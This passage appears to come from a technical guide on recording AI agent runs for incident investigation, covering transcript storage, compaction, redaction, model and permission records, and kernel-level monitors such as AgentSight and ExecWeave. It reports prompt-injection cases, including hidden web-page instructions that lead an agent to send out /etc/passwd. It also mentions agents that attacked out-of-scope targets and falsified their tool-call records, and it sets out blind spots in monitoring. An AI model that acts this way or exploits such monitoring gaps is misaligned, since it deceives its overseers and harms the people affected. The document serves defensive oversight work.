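The lists take up space too. If each step adds two messages, the 200 lists contain 40,200 hashes, or about 2.6 MB, which is more than the text itself. The total of 4.2 MB is still under 3% of the original 160 MB. To save more space, an operator can record only the new hashes and a reference to the previous call's list.

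OpenTelemetry's Python package already does something similar for system instructions. Since version 0.2b0, it has used the SHA-256 hash of the instructions as the filename and checked whether the file exists before uploading it. The release note mentions this only for system instructions, so the package may still upload the full, growing conversation with every call.

A few details can spoil the scheme:

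- The program should hash the exact bytes it stores, because a different space or order of fields gives a different hash.
- The list needs the hashes of the system instructions and tool definitions as well as the messages, because they are part of the input.
- A message can refer to an image or document by a file identifier or web address. Its hash then covers only the reference, so the operator has to save the file separately.
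- Two customers may have sent identical messages. If both runs share one stored copy, deleting it for one customer damages the other's record. Sharing copies only within a run avoids this and keeps most of the saving.

### When the input differs from the visible conversation

Saving only the conversation the user saw may not be enough, because the harness can change the model's input between calls and the user's screen may not show the change.

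Compaction is the biggest change. Suppose a user tells a coding agent early on not to touch the archive folder. Sixty calls later, the harness replaces the older messages with a summary that omits this instruction, and the agent deletes the folder. Anyone reading the visible conversation would conclude that the agent had ignored the user. The lists of hashes show otherwise (labels stand for the hashes here):

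```
call 61   sys  m1  m2  m3  ...  m119
call 62   sys  s1  m120  m121  r1
```

The instruction, `m3`, is missing from call 62. The investigator can open the summary, `s1`, and confirm that it doesn't mention the archive. The fault is then in the summary, so a stricter instruction to the agent might not prevent the same failure.

Harnesses also shorten tool results. If a test program prints 3,000 lines with a failure on line 2,400, and the harness gives the agent only the first 200, the agent may report that everything passed. The tool span may contain all 3,000 lines, depending on where the instrumentation captures the result. An investigator should compare the span with the tool message in the next model input before concluding that the agent lied.

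The last item in call 62, `r1`, is a reminder from the harness, such as a note that a file has changed since the agent read it. Harnesses sometimes put such text in a message with the user's role. An investigator who doesn't know this may blame the user for an instruction that came from the harness.

OpenTelemetry's April 2026 conventions have no attributes on model spans for these changes. They require the messages to be in the order in which the model received them, but they let users filter or shorten the list. An operator therefore has to add fields like these:

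| Change | Fields to record |
|---|---|
| Compaction | Time; what triggered it; hashes of the removed messages; hash of the summary; the model and instructions that produced the summary; token counts before and after |
| Shortened tool result | Hash and length of the complete result; the part that the model received; the limit that applied; where the complete result is |
| Inserted text | Hash of the text; the component that inserted it; the role it had in the input; the reason; whether the user could see it |
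| Deleted or edited message | Hashes before and after; who or what made the change; the reason |

A trace should record compaction as its own event, linked to the next model call. A model usually writes the summary, so the trace should also include a model span with that call's input and output. Claude Code's compaction event omits the summary, so a reader can tell that the agent may have lost an instruction, but not which one. If a provider compacts the conversation on its own servers and returns an encrypted result, the harness can't record the text and should note this in the event.

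### Redaction before and after export

Redaction replaces sensitive text, such as a password, with a placeholder. The best place for it depends on which copies of the text exist.

An upload hook can redact text inside the agent's own program. In OpenTelemetry's design, the instrumentation writes text to the span only after the hook has run, so the same hook can redact both the uploaded copy and the span. In the OpenAI instrumentation, however, a hook passed in code overrides one set by an environment variable. A developer who adds a redacting hook in code can accidentally turn off the ready-made upload, and the text is then uploaded only if the new hook does it.

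A company can also redact traces in a collector, a service that receives them from many programs and forwards them to a backend. Honeycomb's *OpenTelemetry Collector Configuration for LLM Observability* (2026) recommends this because a company can write its redaction rules once and apply them before the data leaves its network. But text that a hook uploads straight to storage never passes through the collector, so the company needs a second set of rules for it.

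Redaction in the backend happens after export, so the backend's owner has already received the secret. It still protects against curious colleagues and later leaks, but a company should replace any password that reached the backend.

A placeholder can also mislead an investigator. If the stored input contains `[EMAIL]`, the model may have received the real address, or a filter may have removed it before the call. In the second case, an agent that emailed the wrong person may never have had the right address. The record should show which rule made each replacement and whether it did so before or after the model received the text.

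Numbered placeholders preserve more evidence than identical ones. If the user asked the agent to write to `email_1` and the agent wrote to `email_2`, the mistake is obvious even though both addresses are redacted.

### Truncation, previews and hashes

Besides the limit on attributes, a backend may limit the size of a whole batch of telemetry, and long inputs can exceed both limits. January 2026 release notes on NewReleases describe a change that makes a tracing library report when a server rejects a batch as too large. Without such reports, the batch can be lost without anyone noticing.

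Cutting the end off an oversized input is the worst way to make it fit. At four bytes a token, a 64 KB limit holds about 16,000 tokens, which the agent in the storage example exceeds on its ninth call. All later inputs begin with the same messages, so the backend would store about 190 copies of that opening and none of the messages after it. The cut would also leave invalid JSON that many programs can't read.

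OpenTelemetry lets instrumentation shorten individual messages while keeping the JSON structure intact. This preserves the order of the conversation and the start of each message. The span should still include the original length of any shortened message, because otherwise readers can't tell whether a message that stops mid-sentence was shortened or the model stopped there.

Some operators store only a preview of each message, such as the first 200 characters. This is a serious weakness when investigating prompt injection, because the preview could omit instructions that an attacker hid at the bottom of a long web page.

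A hash covers the whole message but can't be turned back into text. It is useful when another copy exists. Suppose a supplier claims that its email to an agent contained no payment instructions. If the supplier's copy has the same hash as the message in the agent's input, the two are almost certainly identical. If the hashes differ, the texts differ, but possibly only by a single space.

A matching hash doesn't prove that the model received the message, since that depends on whether the harness recorded its input correctly. It also doesn't prove that the record is unaltered, because someone who can change both the text and the stored hash can make them match again.

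Hashing short or predictable text does not make it anonymous, because someone can hash every likely value and look for matches. US Social Security numbers, for example, have nine digits, so there are at most a billion of them, and an ordinary computer can hash them all within minutes. A keyed hash mixes in a secret, so only people who have the secret can test guesses. Operators should store the secret apart from the traces.

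### Four forms of reasoning

Many models produce reasoning before they answer, and providers differ in how much of it they return.

| Form | What an investigator can learn |
|---|---|
| Full text | The reasons and doubts that the model wrote before it acted |
| Summary | The main points, possibly without the doubt that mattered |
| Encrypted block | That the model reasoned, and whether a later call received the same block |
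| Token count | How much the model reasoned |

The full text is the most useful form to record. A summary of the agents' reasoning behind the Hugging Face attack, for example, might have left out that they knew the attack was out of scope.

In OpenTelemetry's Python package, the message part for reasoning has a single text field, `content`, and no field for whether that text is complete or a summary. Operators should add a label for this, because a reader may otherwise take the absence of a suspicious thought in a summary as evidence that the model never had one.

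Encrypted blocks are worth keeping even though the operator can't read them, because the provider might be able to decrypt them during an investigation. A harness like Codex's can store them with the reasoning summaries.

If the provider returns no reasoning text, the trace may contain only the number of reasoning tokens. The .NET source file *OpenTelemetryRealtimeClientSession.cs* lists the attribute `gen_ai.usage.reasoning.output_tokens` for this count. A count of 6,000 before a deletion and 40 before the other steps suggests that the deletion was difficult for the model, but doesn't show whether the difficulty concerned permission or the correct command.

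### Whether to keep the text

Storage cost is the weakest reason for leaving the text out. Using hashes reduces the 160 MB run to about 4 MB, which a company that pays for 200 model calls can afford to store.

Privacy and secrets are better reasons. People tell agents about their health, debts and colleagues. A coding agent may open a configuration file to check one setting and copy every password in it into the transcript. Anyone who can search the traces or breaks into the backend can then find those passwords. Redaction helps, but a rule that matches card numbers won't catch a description of someone's illness.

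Leaving out the text also makes incidents much harder to investigate. In the archive example, an investigator couldn't even tell whether the user had protected the folder. Without the text, Anthropic couldn't have explained in July why its models had attacked real companies in April.

Storing the text separately, with stricter access, is a good answer to part of this conflict. Engineers can still use the spans every day, but only a few people can open the text, and each access requires a written reason and a log entry. The agent's program needs permission to add files but not to read or delete them. Ezell and colleagues suggest that the company delete the text after a fixed period unless an investigation begins. Wang advises settling such rules before turning capture on, including which environments may record text, what to filter and where the data may go.

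But the text still exists, so a court can demand it and an attacker can steal it. A privacy law may also forbid the company from collecting it at all. Separate storage also means the company has to keep two systems consistent. If it retains spans for a year but text for only 30 days, most of the references in its spans will point to deleted text.

The text is usually worth keeping in separate storage when an agent can spend money, delete data or contact people, because a mistake can hurt someone who never used the agent and has no record of their own. The case for keeping the text is weaker when an agent only answers medical questions. Its operator could reasonably store keyed hashes of the conversations and let the patients keep the text. If a patient complained about bad advice, the operator could check the patient's copy against the hash.

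## Recording which model, instructions and permissions were in force

A transcript can contain every word a model received without showing which model it was, which version of the harness sent the text, or who had authority to allow the next action. The operator has to save these facts during the run because many of them change within months.

### Why a model name is weak evidence

Some model names, such as `gpt-5-2025-08-07`, refer to one released version, called a snapshot. Others are aliases, which refer to whichever snapshot the provider currently assigns. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), the company moved the alias `gpt-realtime-mini` to a newer snapshot on January 13, so the same code could reach a different model from one day to the next. The alias `chat-latest` moves more often. OpenAI introduced it in May 2026 and changed the model behind it in June, August, October and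 November.

A model's behavior can also change while its name stays the same. In February, OpenAI made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster by changing the software that runs it, and said the model was unchanged. In March, it fixed a bug in how GPT-5.4 processed images. A November copy of OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) lists a similar fix for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on September 25, three days after their release, with advice that customers rerun evaluations. An agent that misread a scanned invoice on September 24 might have read it correctly two days later under the same model name.

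Settings have similar problems. GPT-5 reasoned at `medium` effort unless the developer chose otherwise, while GPT-5.1 defaulted to `none`. If a harness doesn't set the effort, its trace will have no value for it, and that upgrade could turn reasoning off without changing the recorded settings. A recorded value can also be wrong. Until January 2026, OpenAI's `gpt-image-1.5` applied high fidelity to some image edits even when the request specified `low`.

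Many companies also send their model calls through a gateway, a service that forwards requests to one or more providers. The gateway may send a request to a cheaper model, or to a different host for the same model. Since June 2026, for example, Amazon Bedrock has offered OpenAI models through an interface compatible with OpenAI's own, so the code for calling either service can look nearly the same. *Gen AI*, OpenTelemetry's list of GenAI attributes, includes a provider value, `gcp.gen_ai`, for Google calls where the instrumentation can't identify which Google service answered.

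Some gateways and harnesses switch to a fallback model when the first choice fails. Suppose OpenAI returns error 503, its code for a temporarily overloaded model, and a smaller model answers instead. If the harness made the switch, its trace should contain both the failed call and the successful one, but if the gateway made it, the harness may record only the successful call. The gateway's log should therefore record each model it tried, the reason for switching, and the identifier of the response it passed on.

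### Comparing the identifiers

Four fields help to establish which model answered:

| Field | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Requested model | What the application asked for | Which snapshot or provider answered |
| Responding model | The name that the service returned | Whether a gateway changed the name; changes to the software around the model |
| Response identifier | Which call to look for in the provider's log | Everything else, if the provider has deleted that log |
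| Provider fingerprint | Whether the reported configuration matches that of another call | What changed, and whether it mattered |

A mismatch between the requested and returned model fields is often harmless, as when a call to `gpt-4` returns `gpt-4-0613`. An unexpected model family points to a fallback or a routing error. If an alias comes back unchanged, the operator has to infer the snapshot from the date of the call and the provider's changelog. The provider can also switch an alias to a new snapshot in the middle of a long run, so the harness should save these fields for every call.

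The fingerprint is often the least useful evidence of the four. OpenAI's *Advanced usage* says that a different fingerprint may mean different outputs because of changes on OpenAI's side. But the forum post *AI model fingerprints are not unique* reports a user's test of old GPT-3.5 models in which four calls to one snapshot returned two different fingerprints. OpenAI was apparently running several configurations at once, so a different fingerprint on the next call didn't necessarily mean that it had updated anything.

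Newer agents may have no fingerprint, because OpenAI documents the field for its Chat Completions interface, while GPT-6 Astra and several later models accept tool calls only through the newer Responses interface. Operators should still save the fingerprint whenever the provider returns one. It takes up a few bytes, and if a new value first appears on the day of an incident, the operator has a reason to ask the provider about it.

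### The run manifest

The model is only one part of the configuration. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up an alleged genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Ezell and colleagues attribute this to a change in its system prompt. According to xAI, the change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. This change would not appear in a log that recorded only the model's name.

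An operator can collect the whole configuration in a manifest, a file that the harness writes when a run starts. Here is one for an imaginary refund agent, with shortened hashes in place of long texts:

```
manifest 4be1
  harness               refund-agent 3.8.2, commit 9f2c41d
  uncommitted changes   none
  library versions      77a0
  requested model       gpt-6.1-sol
  reasoning effort      medium
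  other sampling        not set
  system instructions   c31e
  tool definitions      08bd
  instruction files     refund-policy.md  d94a
  safety filters        card-number filter 2.1, on
  feature flags         bulk_refunds = off
```

The commit identifies the exact source code the harness ran only if nobody had edited the code since that commit, so the manifest has a separate line for uncommitted changes. Feature flags are switches that change a program's behavior without new code, so two runs from the same commit can behave differently if their flags differ.

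Instruction files are easy to forget. Coding agents often read a file such as `AGENTS.md` from the repository they are working in, so anyone who can edit the repository, sometimes including the agent itself, can change the agent's instructions. The manifest should identify the text that the harness loaded, because the file may have changed by the time of an investigation.

References to a provider's storage are risky for the same reason. OpenAI let customers save a prompt on its servers and refer to it by an identifier, with an optional version number. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists November 30, 2026 as the scheduled shutdown date for these prompts. After that date, a trace that contains only the identifier could be useless for recovering the prompt, even if the customer kept every span.

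The trace should record each safety filter's version and settings, and log each intervention as an event. Some filters run on the provider's side. For example, OpenAI checks supported requests for signs of misalignment during agent work with GPT-6 Astra, and a check can stop the conversation for review. If the trace doesn't record the stop, an investigator might think the agent abandoned the task.

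The harness calculates a hash of the finished manifest and puts it on every model span. For a run with 300 model calls and 60 KB of instructions and tool definitions, storing the text once and the hash on each span takes about 79 KB, compared with 18 MB for repeating the text on each span. The GenAI attribute list has no name for such a hash, so an operator has to invent one, such as `acme.manifest.sha256`.

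It may seem enough to put the hash on the top span, but configurations can change during a run. Since October 2026, OpenAI has let developers replace the tool list of a running session in its Agents API. Some new tools take effect on the next model call, and built-in ones by the next turn. Developers can also change the reasoning effort in the middle of a conversation with GPT-6 Astra. The harness should write a new manifest after each change:

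```
calls 1–14    manifest 4be1
calls 15–22   manifest 9d07
```

Comparing the two files might show that someone turned on `bulk_refunds` before call 15. If the agent sent 400 refunds on call 16, the investigator would know to check that change first.

An operator's manifest can't cover software that the operator doesn't run. The Agents API uses a version of the Codex harness that OpenAI manages, so a customer may not have its commit hash. In October, OpenAI made background compaction the default there, and the change took effect without customers changing any code. Setting such options explicitly helps because the manifest then contains the value the customer requested. Ezell and colleagues suggest that incident reports link to archived copies of a tool's public documentation from the time of the incident, and an operator could archive the provider's changelog in the same way.

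### Who allowed the action

A tool span may show that the agent refunded $180. Whether it had permission to do so is a separate question, and it deserves fields of its own:

```
action            refund_order   arguments 71c9
on behalf of      customer 5521
credential        service key refunds-03
scope             refunds up to $200
supplied by       developer
rule              refund policy 12, rule 4: ask staff above $100
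decided by        person, staff member 88
shown             "Refund order 1182?"   screen text b20e
asked, answered   14:02:10, 14:02:12
answer            allow once
```

The agent acted for a customer but used the developer's credential. If every customer's agent shares `refunds-03`, the payment system's log has the same weakness as with OpenAI's shared Artifactory credential. Ezell and colleagues list four ways an agent may have gained access to a tool: the tool had no access requirements, the user supplied a credential, the developer supplied one, or the agent created its own account. The last is rare in ordinary products but would matter a great deal to an investigator.

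The record can identify a key without storing its secret by using the key's public identifier, or a keyed hash if it has none. Some companies now use short-lived tokens instead of permanent keys. For these, the record needs both the token's identifier and the identity that obtained the token. Since August 2026, OpenAI customers have been able to view usage by key. If each agent has its own key, the operator can check the number of model calls in the traces against OpenAI's count.

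The trace should record the permissions in force at the time of each call, since someone may narrow them after an incident. These permissions also show what else the agent could have done. A wrong refund from an agent with a $200 limit is a smaller problem than the same refund from an agent with full access to the company's bank account.

An approval can come from four places:

- A person answered a request.
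- A written rule allowed the action.
- A model reviewed the request.
- No rule applied, and the harness allowed the action by default.

Many logs store an action permitted by default as "allowed", just like one permitted by a rule. The difference matters because a default, unlike a written rule, may cover a kind of action that nobody considered. When a rule applies, the record should include its version and exact wording. When an earlier answer such as "always allow" covers the action, the record should point to that answer. Claude Code's `config` source, for instance, doesn't do this.

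In October 2026, OpenAI added an `auto_review` setting to the Agents API, which has a model approve or deny supported requests based on the conversation's intent and the risk. Operators who use it should save the reviewing model's name, input and answer where they can, as they do for the agent. The reviewer relies partly on the conversation, so text that misled the agent might mislead the reviewer too.

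Some permissions come from outside the run. Ezell and colleagues describe a browser agent whose log may not show whether the user or the agent accepted a data collection policy in an earlier session. The user may be the only one who knows which accounts and permissions they gave the agent, so a developer may have to ask them.

Responsibility for an approval can depend on what the approver saw. In the refund example, the staff member saw an order number but no amount, and answered after two seconds. The record contains a valid human approval, but the staff member had no way to notice that the refund was too large, so the fault lies mostly with whoever designed the screen. An investigator who had only "approved by staff member 88" would probably blame the staff member instead.

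The operator should save the approval request as it appeared on the screen, including any shortening, along with the choices offered. The record should also include a hash of the arguments at the time of approval. If it differs from the hash of the arguments that the tool received, the arguments changed after approval and the tool received arguments that nobody had approved.

### Different outputs at temperature zero

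The transcript needs to be saved along with the configuration, because running the agent again after something goes wrong can't be relied on to reproduce the original run. This is true even when the prompt is short and the model's temperature is zero, although at that setting the model always picks the most probable next token, so the same input should give the same output.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, reports how much one model's output varied at temperature zero. Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, an open model, received the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times and generated 1,000 tokens each time. It produced 80 different outputs. All 1,000 runs matched for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The most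 common output appeared 78 times, so two runs picked at random would match less than 8% of the time.

The differences start with rounding. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the sum:

$$(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20} = 0 \qquad 0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20}) = 0.1$$

Generating text with a language model normally involves no step whose result depends on which calculation finishes first, according to researchers at Thinking Machines. They point out that the same matrix multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on the same graphics processor, gives the identical result every time. They therefore reject the common assumption that the order varies because thousands of calculations run at once on the processor and finish unpredictably.

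They trace the variation to other people's requests. A server processes several requests together in a batch, and the fastest way to divide up the additions depends on the size of the batch. When the server gets busier, the order of the additions changes, and so do the last digits of the results. This usually has no visible effect, but when two tokens are almost equally probable, it can change which one the model picks, and all later text then builds on that different token.

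The remedy is to keep the order of additions the same for every batch size. Thinking Machines rewrote the three operations where the order matters: normalization, matrix multiplication, and attention (the step in which the model draws on earlier tokens). For example, if the attention step divides 1,000 earlier tokens among several processor cores, ordinary software might use four pieces of 250 one time and a different number of pieces the next. The new version always sets the piece size to 256, which gives three pieces of 256 and one of 232.

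With these changes, all 1,000 outputs were identical, but the new code was slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 short requests took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first version of the new code and 42 seconds with an improved version. The researchers had not put much effort into speed, so further work could probably narrow the gap.

The main experiment used one prompt and one model, and the rate of divergence will differ for others. Identical outputs also require the same hardware and software versions, so these belong in the manifest for anyone who runs their own model. Thinking Machines published its code with an example for vLLM, a popular program for serving models, so operators of open models can try it.

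Customers of hosted models have less control. In November 2023, OpenAI introduced a `seed` setting for "(mostly)" consistent outputs, at first for two models (*How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter*, 2023). Microsoft, which also hosts OpenAI's models, promises only a best effort and warns that longer output limits generally make responses less repeatable. In the forum thread *Lack of determinisim even with temp 0 and fixed seed*, a user reports getting different outputs despite both settings, with no fingerprint to explain them. In *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, another user found that the Responses interface has no seed setting and that the one in Chat Completions is deprecated. GPT-6 Astra doesn't accept a custom temperature either, so its customers can't request the conditions of the Feynman test.

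### What a rerun can still show

Agents make the problem worse because each output affects what happens next. A single different token can lead to a different search, document and decision. Even if the model were perfectly repeatable, an investigator would need the original tool results, which a rerun can't recover if the web page has changed or the customer has closed the account.

The provider may also have retired the model. OpenAI normally gives at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model and at least three months' notice for specialized variants, but notice for preview models can be as short as two weeks. It released `gpt-5.3-chat-latest` in March 2026 and scheduled its shutdown for August 10, about five months later. The model from the Paris weather run, `gpt-4-0613`, had a shutdown date of October 23, 2026. OpenAI may sell some customers dedicated capacity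 to keep a retired model available, so an operator who expects a long investigation should ask about this before the shutdown date.

Old code can stop working too. OpenAI shut down its Assistants API in August 2026, so a harness built on it won't run today, even from the right commit.

Reruns are still useful as experiments. Suppose an agent deleted a folder after reading a web page with hidden instructions. An investigator who has the saved input can send it to the same model 50 times with the hidden instructions and 50 times without them. If the model requests the deletion 31 times in the first set and twice in the second, the instructions very likely contributed. The investigator should intercept the tool calls so that the reruns don't delete anything.

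This works only because someone saved the input. Repeatable models would make such records more valuable, because an investigator could rerun a saved input and check whether the output exactly matches the saved one. A mismatch would suggest that someone had altered the record or that the manifest was wrong.

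## Recording what a tool call changed

A trace can show that a known model, with valid permission, requested a shell command that ran for two seconds and succeeded, without showing what the command did. Suppose a coding agent runs this to clear out some old files:

```
rm -rf $WORK_DIR/data
```

When the model writes `rm -rf $WORK_DIR/data`, the shell replaces `$WORK_DIR` with its value before it starts `rm`. If the variable isn't set, the command becomes `rm -rf /data`, which on this server deletes every customer's files. The harness's span contains the command as the model wrote it, so it looks the same whether or not the variable was set.

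OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for CLI (command line interface) programs* require the program's name, its process identifier (the number the operating system gives a running program) and its exit code. They also define an attribute for the arguments "as received by the process", which would show `/data`, but instrumentation shouldn't collect it by default unless something removes sensitive data first. They have no attributes for the other processes the command started, the files it changed or the servers it reached.

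An exit code of 0, the code for success, doesn't prove that every command in a tool call succeeded. For example, `./migrate.sh; echo finished` normally returns 0 even if the migration failed, because the shell returns the exit code of the last command.

### Fields that describe the effect

Whoever writes the tool, or wraps it in code of their own, can add these fields:

| Field | What to record | What it can expose |
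|---|---|---|
| Resolved target | The host, database, path and account that the tool really used | A correct command on the wrong system |
| Exact command | The command after the shell has filled in variables | An empty or wrong variable |
| Exit code | The code of each command in a sequence | A failure hidden by a later success |
| Version before and after | A hash or revision number | A missing change, or somebody else's edit in between |
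| Transaction or request identifier | The identifier assigned by the system that did the work | The matching entry in that system's log |
| Number affected | Rows, files or messages | A change much wider than the agent intended |
| Retry count | The number of repeats, and how each attempt ended | An action that happened twice |

The exact command can contain passwords, so it needs the same redaction as a transcript.

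Here are the fields for a file write. A user has asked the agent to raise a limit in the test configuration:

```
tool call         call_52
command           write_file config/limits.yaml
path resolved     /srv/live/config/limits.yaml
host, account     refunds-02, deploy
before            5a0c   412 bytes
after             e771   413 bytes
files affected    1
exit code         0
retries           0
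```

The path the agent requested looked reasonable, but `config` was a link to the live system's folder. Only the resolved path shows this. A local file write has no transaction identifier, so the record has to use the tool call's identifier instead.

The tool should calculate the second hash by reading the file back from disk. If it hashes the text it meant to write, a half-finished write looks complete. If the first hash differs from the hash of the version the agent read earlier, someone else edited the file in the meantime, and the agent may have overwritten their work. If the old file is small, the tool should also keep a copy so that someone can restore it.

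For a database statement, suppose a customer asks the refund agent to cancel one order. A default span might include:

```
db.system.name    postgresql
db.namespace      shop
server.address    db.shop.internal
db.query.text     UPDATE orders SET status = $1 WHERE customer_id = $2
```

The operator's own fields add the rest:

```
server selected   db-eu-2
account           refund_agent
parameters        $1 = cancelled   $2 = 5521
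status code       00000 (success)
transaction       7741902, committed
rows affected     14
old values        file 6b3d
retries           1 (first attempt 7741896 timed out, rolled back)
```

The statement selects orders by customer, so it cancelled all 14 of this customer's orders. The row count makes the mistake obvious, and the file of old values lets somebody reverse it.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for SQL databases client operations* are marked stable, unlike the GenAI conventions, but they have no attribute for the number of rows changed, the account, the transaction or the retries. The opt-in `db.response.returned_rows` counts the rows a query returns, and an ordinary update returns none. The server address comes from the program's configuration, even if a different server handled the statement. Parameter values are also opt-in, and instrumentation shouldn't record them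 for batches. If an agent sends 500 updates to customer records in one batch, the span can contain the statement's template and the batch size without identifying any of the customers.

The tool has to wait until the transaction ends to record the outcome, because a database can accept a statement and later undo it. After a timeout, it may be unclear whether the database committed the change. If the tool obtained the transaction identifier before the timeout, someone can use it to check in the database.

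The tool itself reports all these fields. A shell tool usually can't list what a script's child processes did, and some of the agents behind the Hugging Face attack falsified the record of their tool calls. To check the tool's report, the operator needs a record made at a lower layer of the system.

### Recording from the kernel

An ordinary program must go through the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open a file, start another program or connect to a server. Each such request to the kernel is a system call. On Linux, eBPF lets an administrator attach small programs to system calls and other kernel events. Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Agent-Warden* that the kernel checks each of these programs before loading it and rejects any it can't verify as safe, such as one that might never finish. An accepted program runs whenever its event occurs and passes a record to software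 outside the kernel.

Recording with eBPF requires no changes to the agent, and it also covers scripts that the agent has just written, which nobody could have instrumented. But an agent with administrator rights could unload the eBPF programs, so operators should deny it those rights and send the records to another machine.

A kernel record has the opposite weakness from a trace. It can show that process 4410 deleted `/data`, but not which instruction or tool call led to the deletion.

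### AgentSight

Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*, try to join the two kinds of record. Their system works in four steps:

1. It captures the model's text. An agent encrypts its traffic to the model provider, so AgentSight attaches probes to the functions in libraries such as OpenSSL that send and receive the data, where the text is still readable.
2. It captures actions, including process starts, file opens and network connections. A filter in the kernel passes on only events from the agent and the processes descended from it.
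3. It links the two streams using three clues: whether the process descends from the agent, whether the event came shortly after a model reply (within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds), and whether a file name, web address or command in the reply reappears in a system call.
4. It gives the linked events to a second language model, which acts as a security analyst and returns an assessment with a confidence score.

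The first step has a consequence for privacy. AgentSight reads the prompts even if the operator has left content capture off in the harness.

In the first of three case studies, an agent had to download and build a C program. The project's README file sent it to a web page, where hidden instructions made it read `/etc/passwd`, a list of the machine's user accounts, and send the list to an outside server. AgentSight recorded the sequence from the web page to the outgoing connection and merged 521 events into 37. The second model gave the trace a high attack score because the actions made no sense given the agent's stated goal.

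In the second case, a research agent kept repeating a web search with the same wrong arguments. The third case involved six coding agents that sometimes blocked one another by locking files, and its trace had 3,153 events even after linking.

Zheng and colleagues claim too much when they write that the three clues together let AgentSight "definitively establish causal relationships". They don't report how often the links are correct, and a link based on matching time and text is still an inference. If two child processes open the same file just after a reply mentions it, the clues may fit both. They also don't report how often the second model raises an alarm over harmless runs. As with OpenAI's `auto_review`, text that misled the agent might mislead this model too.

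AgentSight slowed Claude Code's study of a code repository by 3.4%, its code writing by 4.9% and its compilation of a project by 0.4%, an average of 2.9%. Each figure comes from only three runs with AgentSight and three without. The compilation difference was 0.32 seconds out of 92, which could easily be chance.

### ExecWeave

*ExecWeave* (Wong and Chen, 2026) describes a system that takes repeated snapshots of running processes and network connections and receives notifications when files change, without using eBPF. This works on Windows, macOS and Linux, although the experiments cover only Linux. The file notifications don't identify which process made the change, but an optional mode on Linux can do so with `strace`, a tool that follows a program's system calls.

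ExecWeave gets the agent's side from adapters for products such as Claude Code and Codex. It then tries to match each command that the agent requested to a process:

1. It opens a time window when the agent requests the command. The window closes after three seconds, or earlier if the tool call ends or the agent requests another command.
2. It collects the processes that started in the window and resemble the command, for example because they have the same program name or the same arguments.
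3. If exactly one process fits, it creates a link. The link lists the supporting events and has two labels, one for "inferred" and one for "not causal".
4. If several fit, or none, it creates no link.

Wong and Chen defend the fourth step by arguing that a false link can get one agent blamed for another's action, which may do more harm than an admitted gap. That seems right for an investigation. In their tests with invented events, ExecWeave made no link when it found several candidates, while a version that chose the candidate nearest in time made false links.

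But the only candidate can also be the wrong one. Suppose an agent runs a short Python script while a scheduled job on the same machine starts another. If ExecWeave misses the agent's script but records the scheduled one, only one process fits, and ExecWeave wrongly links it to the agent. Wong and Chen reproduced this failure by removing the true process from the record. On their test set, a simpler rule that compared only the programs' paths did as well as the full method, so the extra clues have not yet been shown to help.

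Missed processes are common because ExecWeave can't record anything that starts and ends between two snapshots. Wong and Chen launched short processes 30 times for each combination of duration and interval:

| Median duration of the process | Interval between snapshots | Runs that detected it |
|---|---|---|
| 16 ms | 20 ms | 18 of 30 |
| 16 ms | 500 ms | 0 of 30 |
| 61 ms | 100 ms | 21 of 30 |
| 263 ms | 500 ms | 13 of 30 |
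| 513 ms | 500 ms | 30 of 30 |

Many shell commands finish within a few milliseconds, so an empty stretch in such a record is poor evidence that the agent did nothing.

The snapshots also slowed the workloads, by a median of 408.8% on the shortest, which normally took 0.09 seconds, and 62.3% on the longest, which took about 4.1 seconds. These percentages aren't directly comparable with AgentSight's, because Wong and Chen's workloads did little except write files and start processes, whereas a real agent spends much of its time waiting for a model.

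Wong and Chen also tested ExecWeave on one real run of AutoGen, a framework for building agents, with a small local model. ExecWeave recorded all four model requests and the connection to the model's server, and produced a graph of 60 items and 61 links. It linked all three agents in the run to the same process. An operating system's record of that process couldn't have shown which agent had acted.

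### Following a file to its next reader

The effect of a tool call may come much later, when another program reads a file that the agent wrote. Agent-Warden uses eBPF to follow such files. It puts a mark on the agent's process and spreads the mark by four rules:

- A child process inherits its parent's mark.
- A marked process marks any regular file that it writes to.
- A process that reads a marked file becomes marked.
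- When a marked child process ends, its parent becomes marked.

Cui and colleagues tested this with an agent that started a script, which wrote a file and renamed it. An unrelated monitoring program later read the file. The Langfuse trace covered the agent's own application but nothing the monitoring program did. Agent-Warden reconstructed the whole chain in all 120 runs, across two versions of the software and two types of processor, and slowed a separate test workload by 0.2% to 3.5%. Because the researchers wrote the scenario and knew the expected chain, the 120 successes show that the method is repeatable, but not how well it would work on a busy server.

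The marks can spread too far. If a marked child reads one file and ends without passing anything on, its parent still becomes marked, and so does every regular file that the parent writes afterwards. Restarting the machine erases the marks. Agent-Warden also ignores network traffic and some ways of reading and writing files, so it cannot trace a file that an agent uploads and then downloads again.

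### Provenance graphs

Provenance is the history of how something came to exist. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which publishes web standards, has a general model for recording it. W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013) has three basic types:

- An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file or a web page.
- An activity happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities.
- An agent bears some responsibility for an activity or entity. It can be a person, an organization or a piece of software, so the word is broader here than in "language model agent".

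According to W3C's *PROV Model Primer* (2013), each revision of a document is a new entity. The earlier file write therefore involves two versions of `limits.yaml`:

```
entity(limits-v1)
entity(limits-v2)
activity(write-52)
agent(coding-agent)
used(write-52, limits-v1, -)
wasGeneratedBy(limits-v2, write-52, -)
wasDerivedFrom(limits-v2, limits-v1)
wasAssociatedWith(write-52, coding-agent, -)
```

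The `wasDerivedFrom` line is a derivation link. It records that one piece of data drew on another, whereas a parent span records only that one operation took place as part of another. Suppose an agent reads a price list and a supplier's email, then writes a quote with a wrong price. All three tool calls have the same parent span, so the span tree looks the same whichever source the price came from. A derivation link from the quote to the email would identify the email as the source. Such a link can also connect separate runs, as when one agent saves a note on Monday and another uses it on Thursday.

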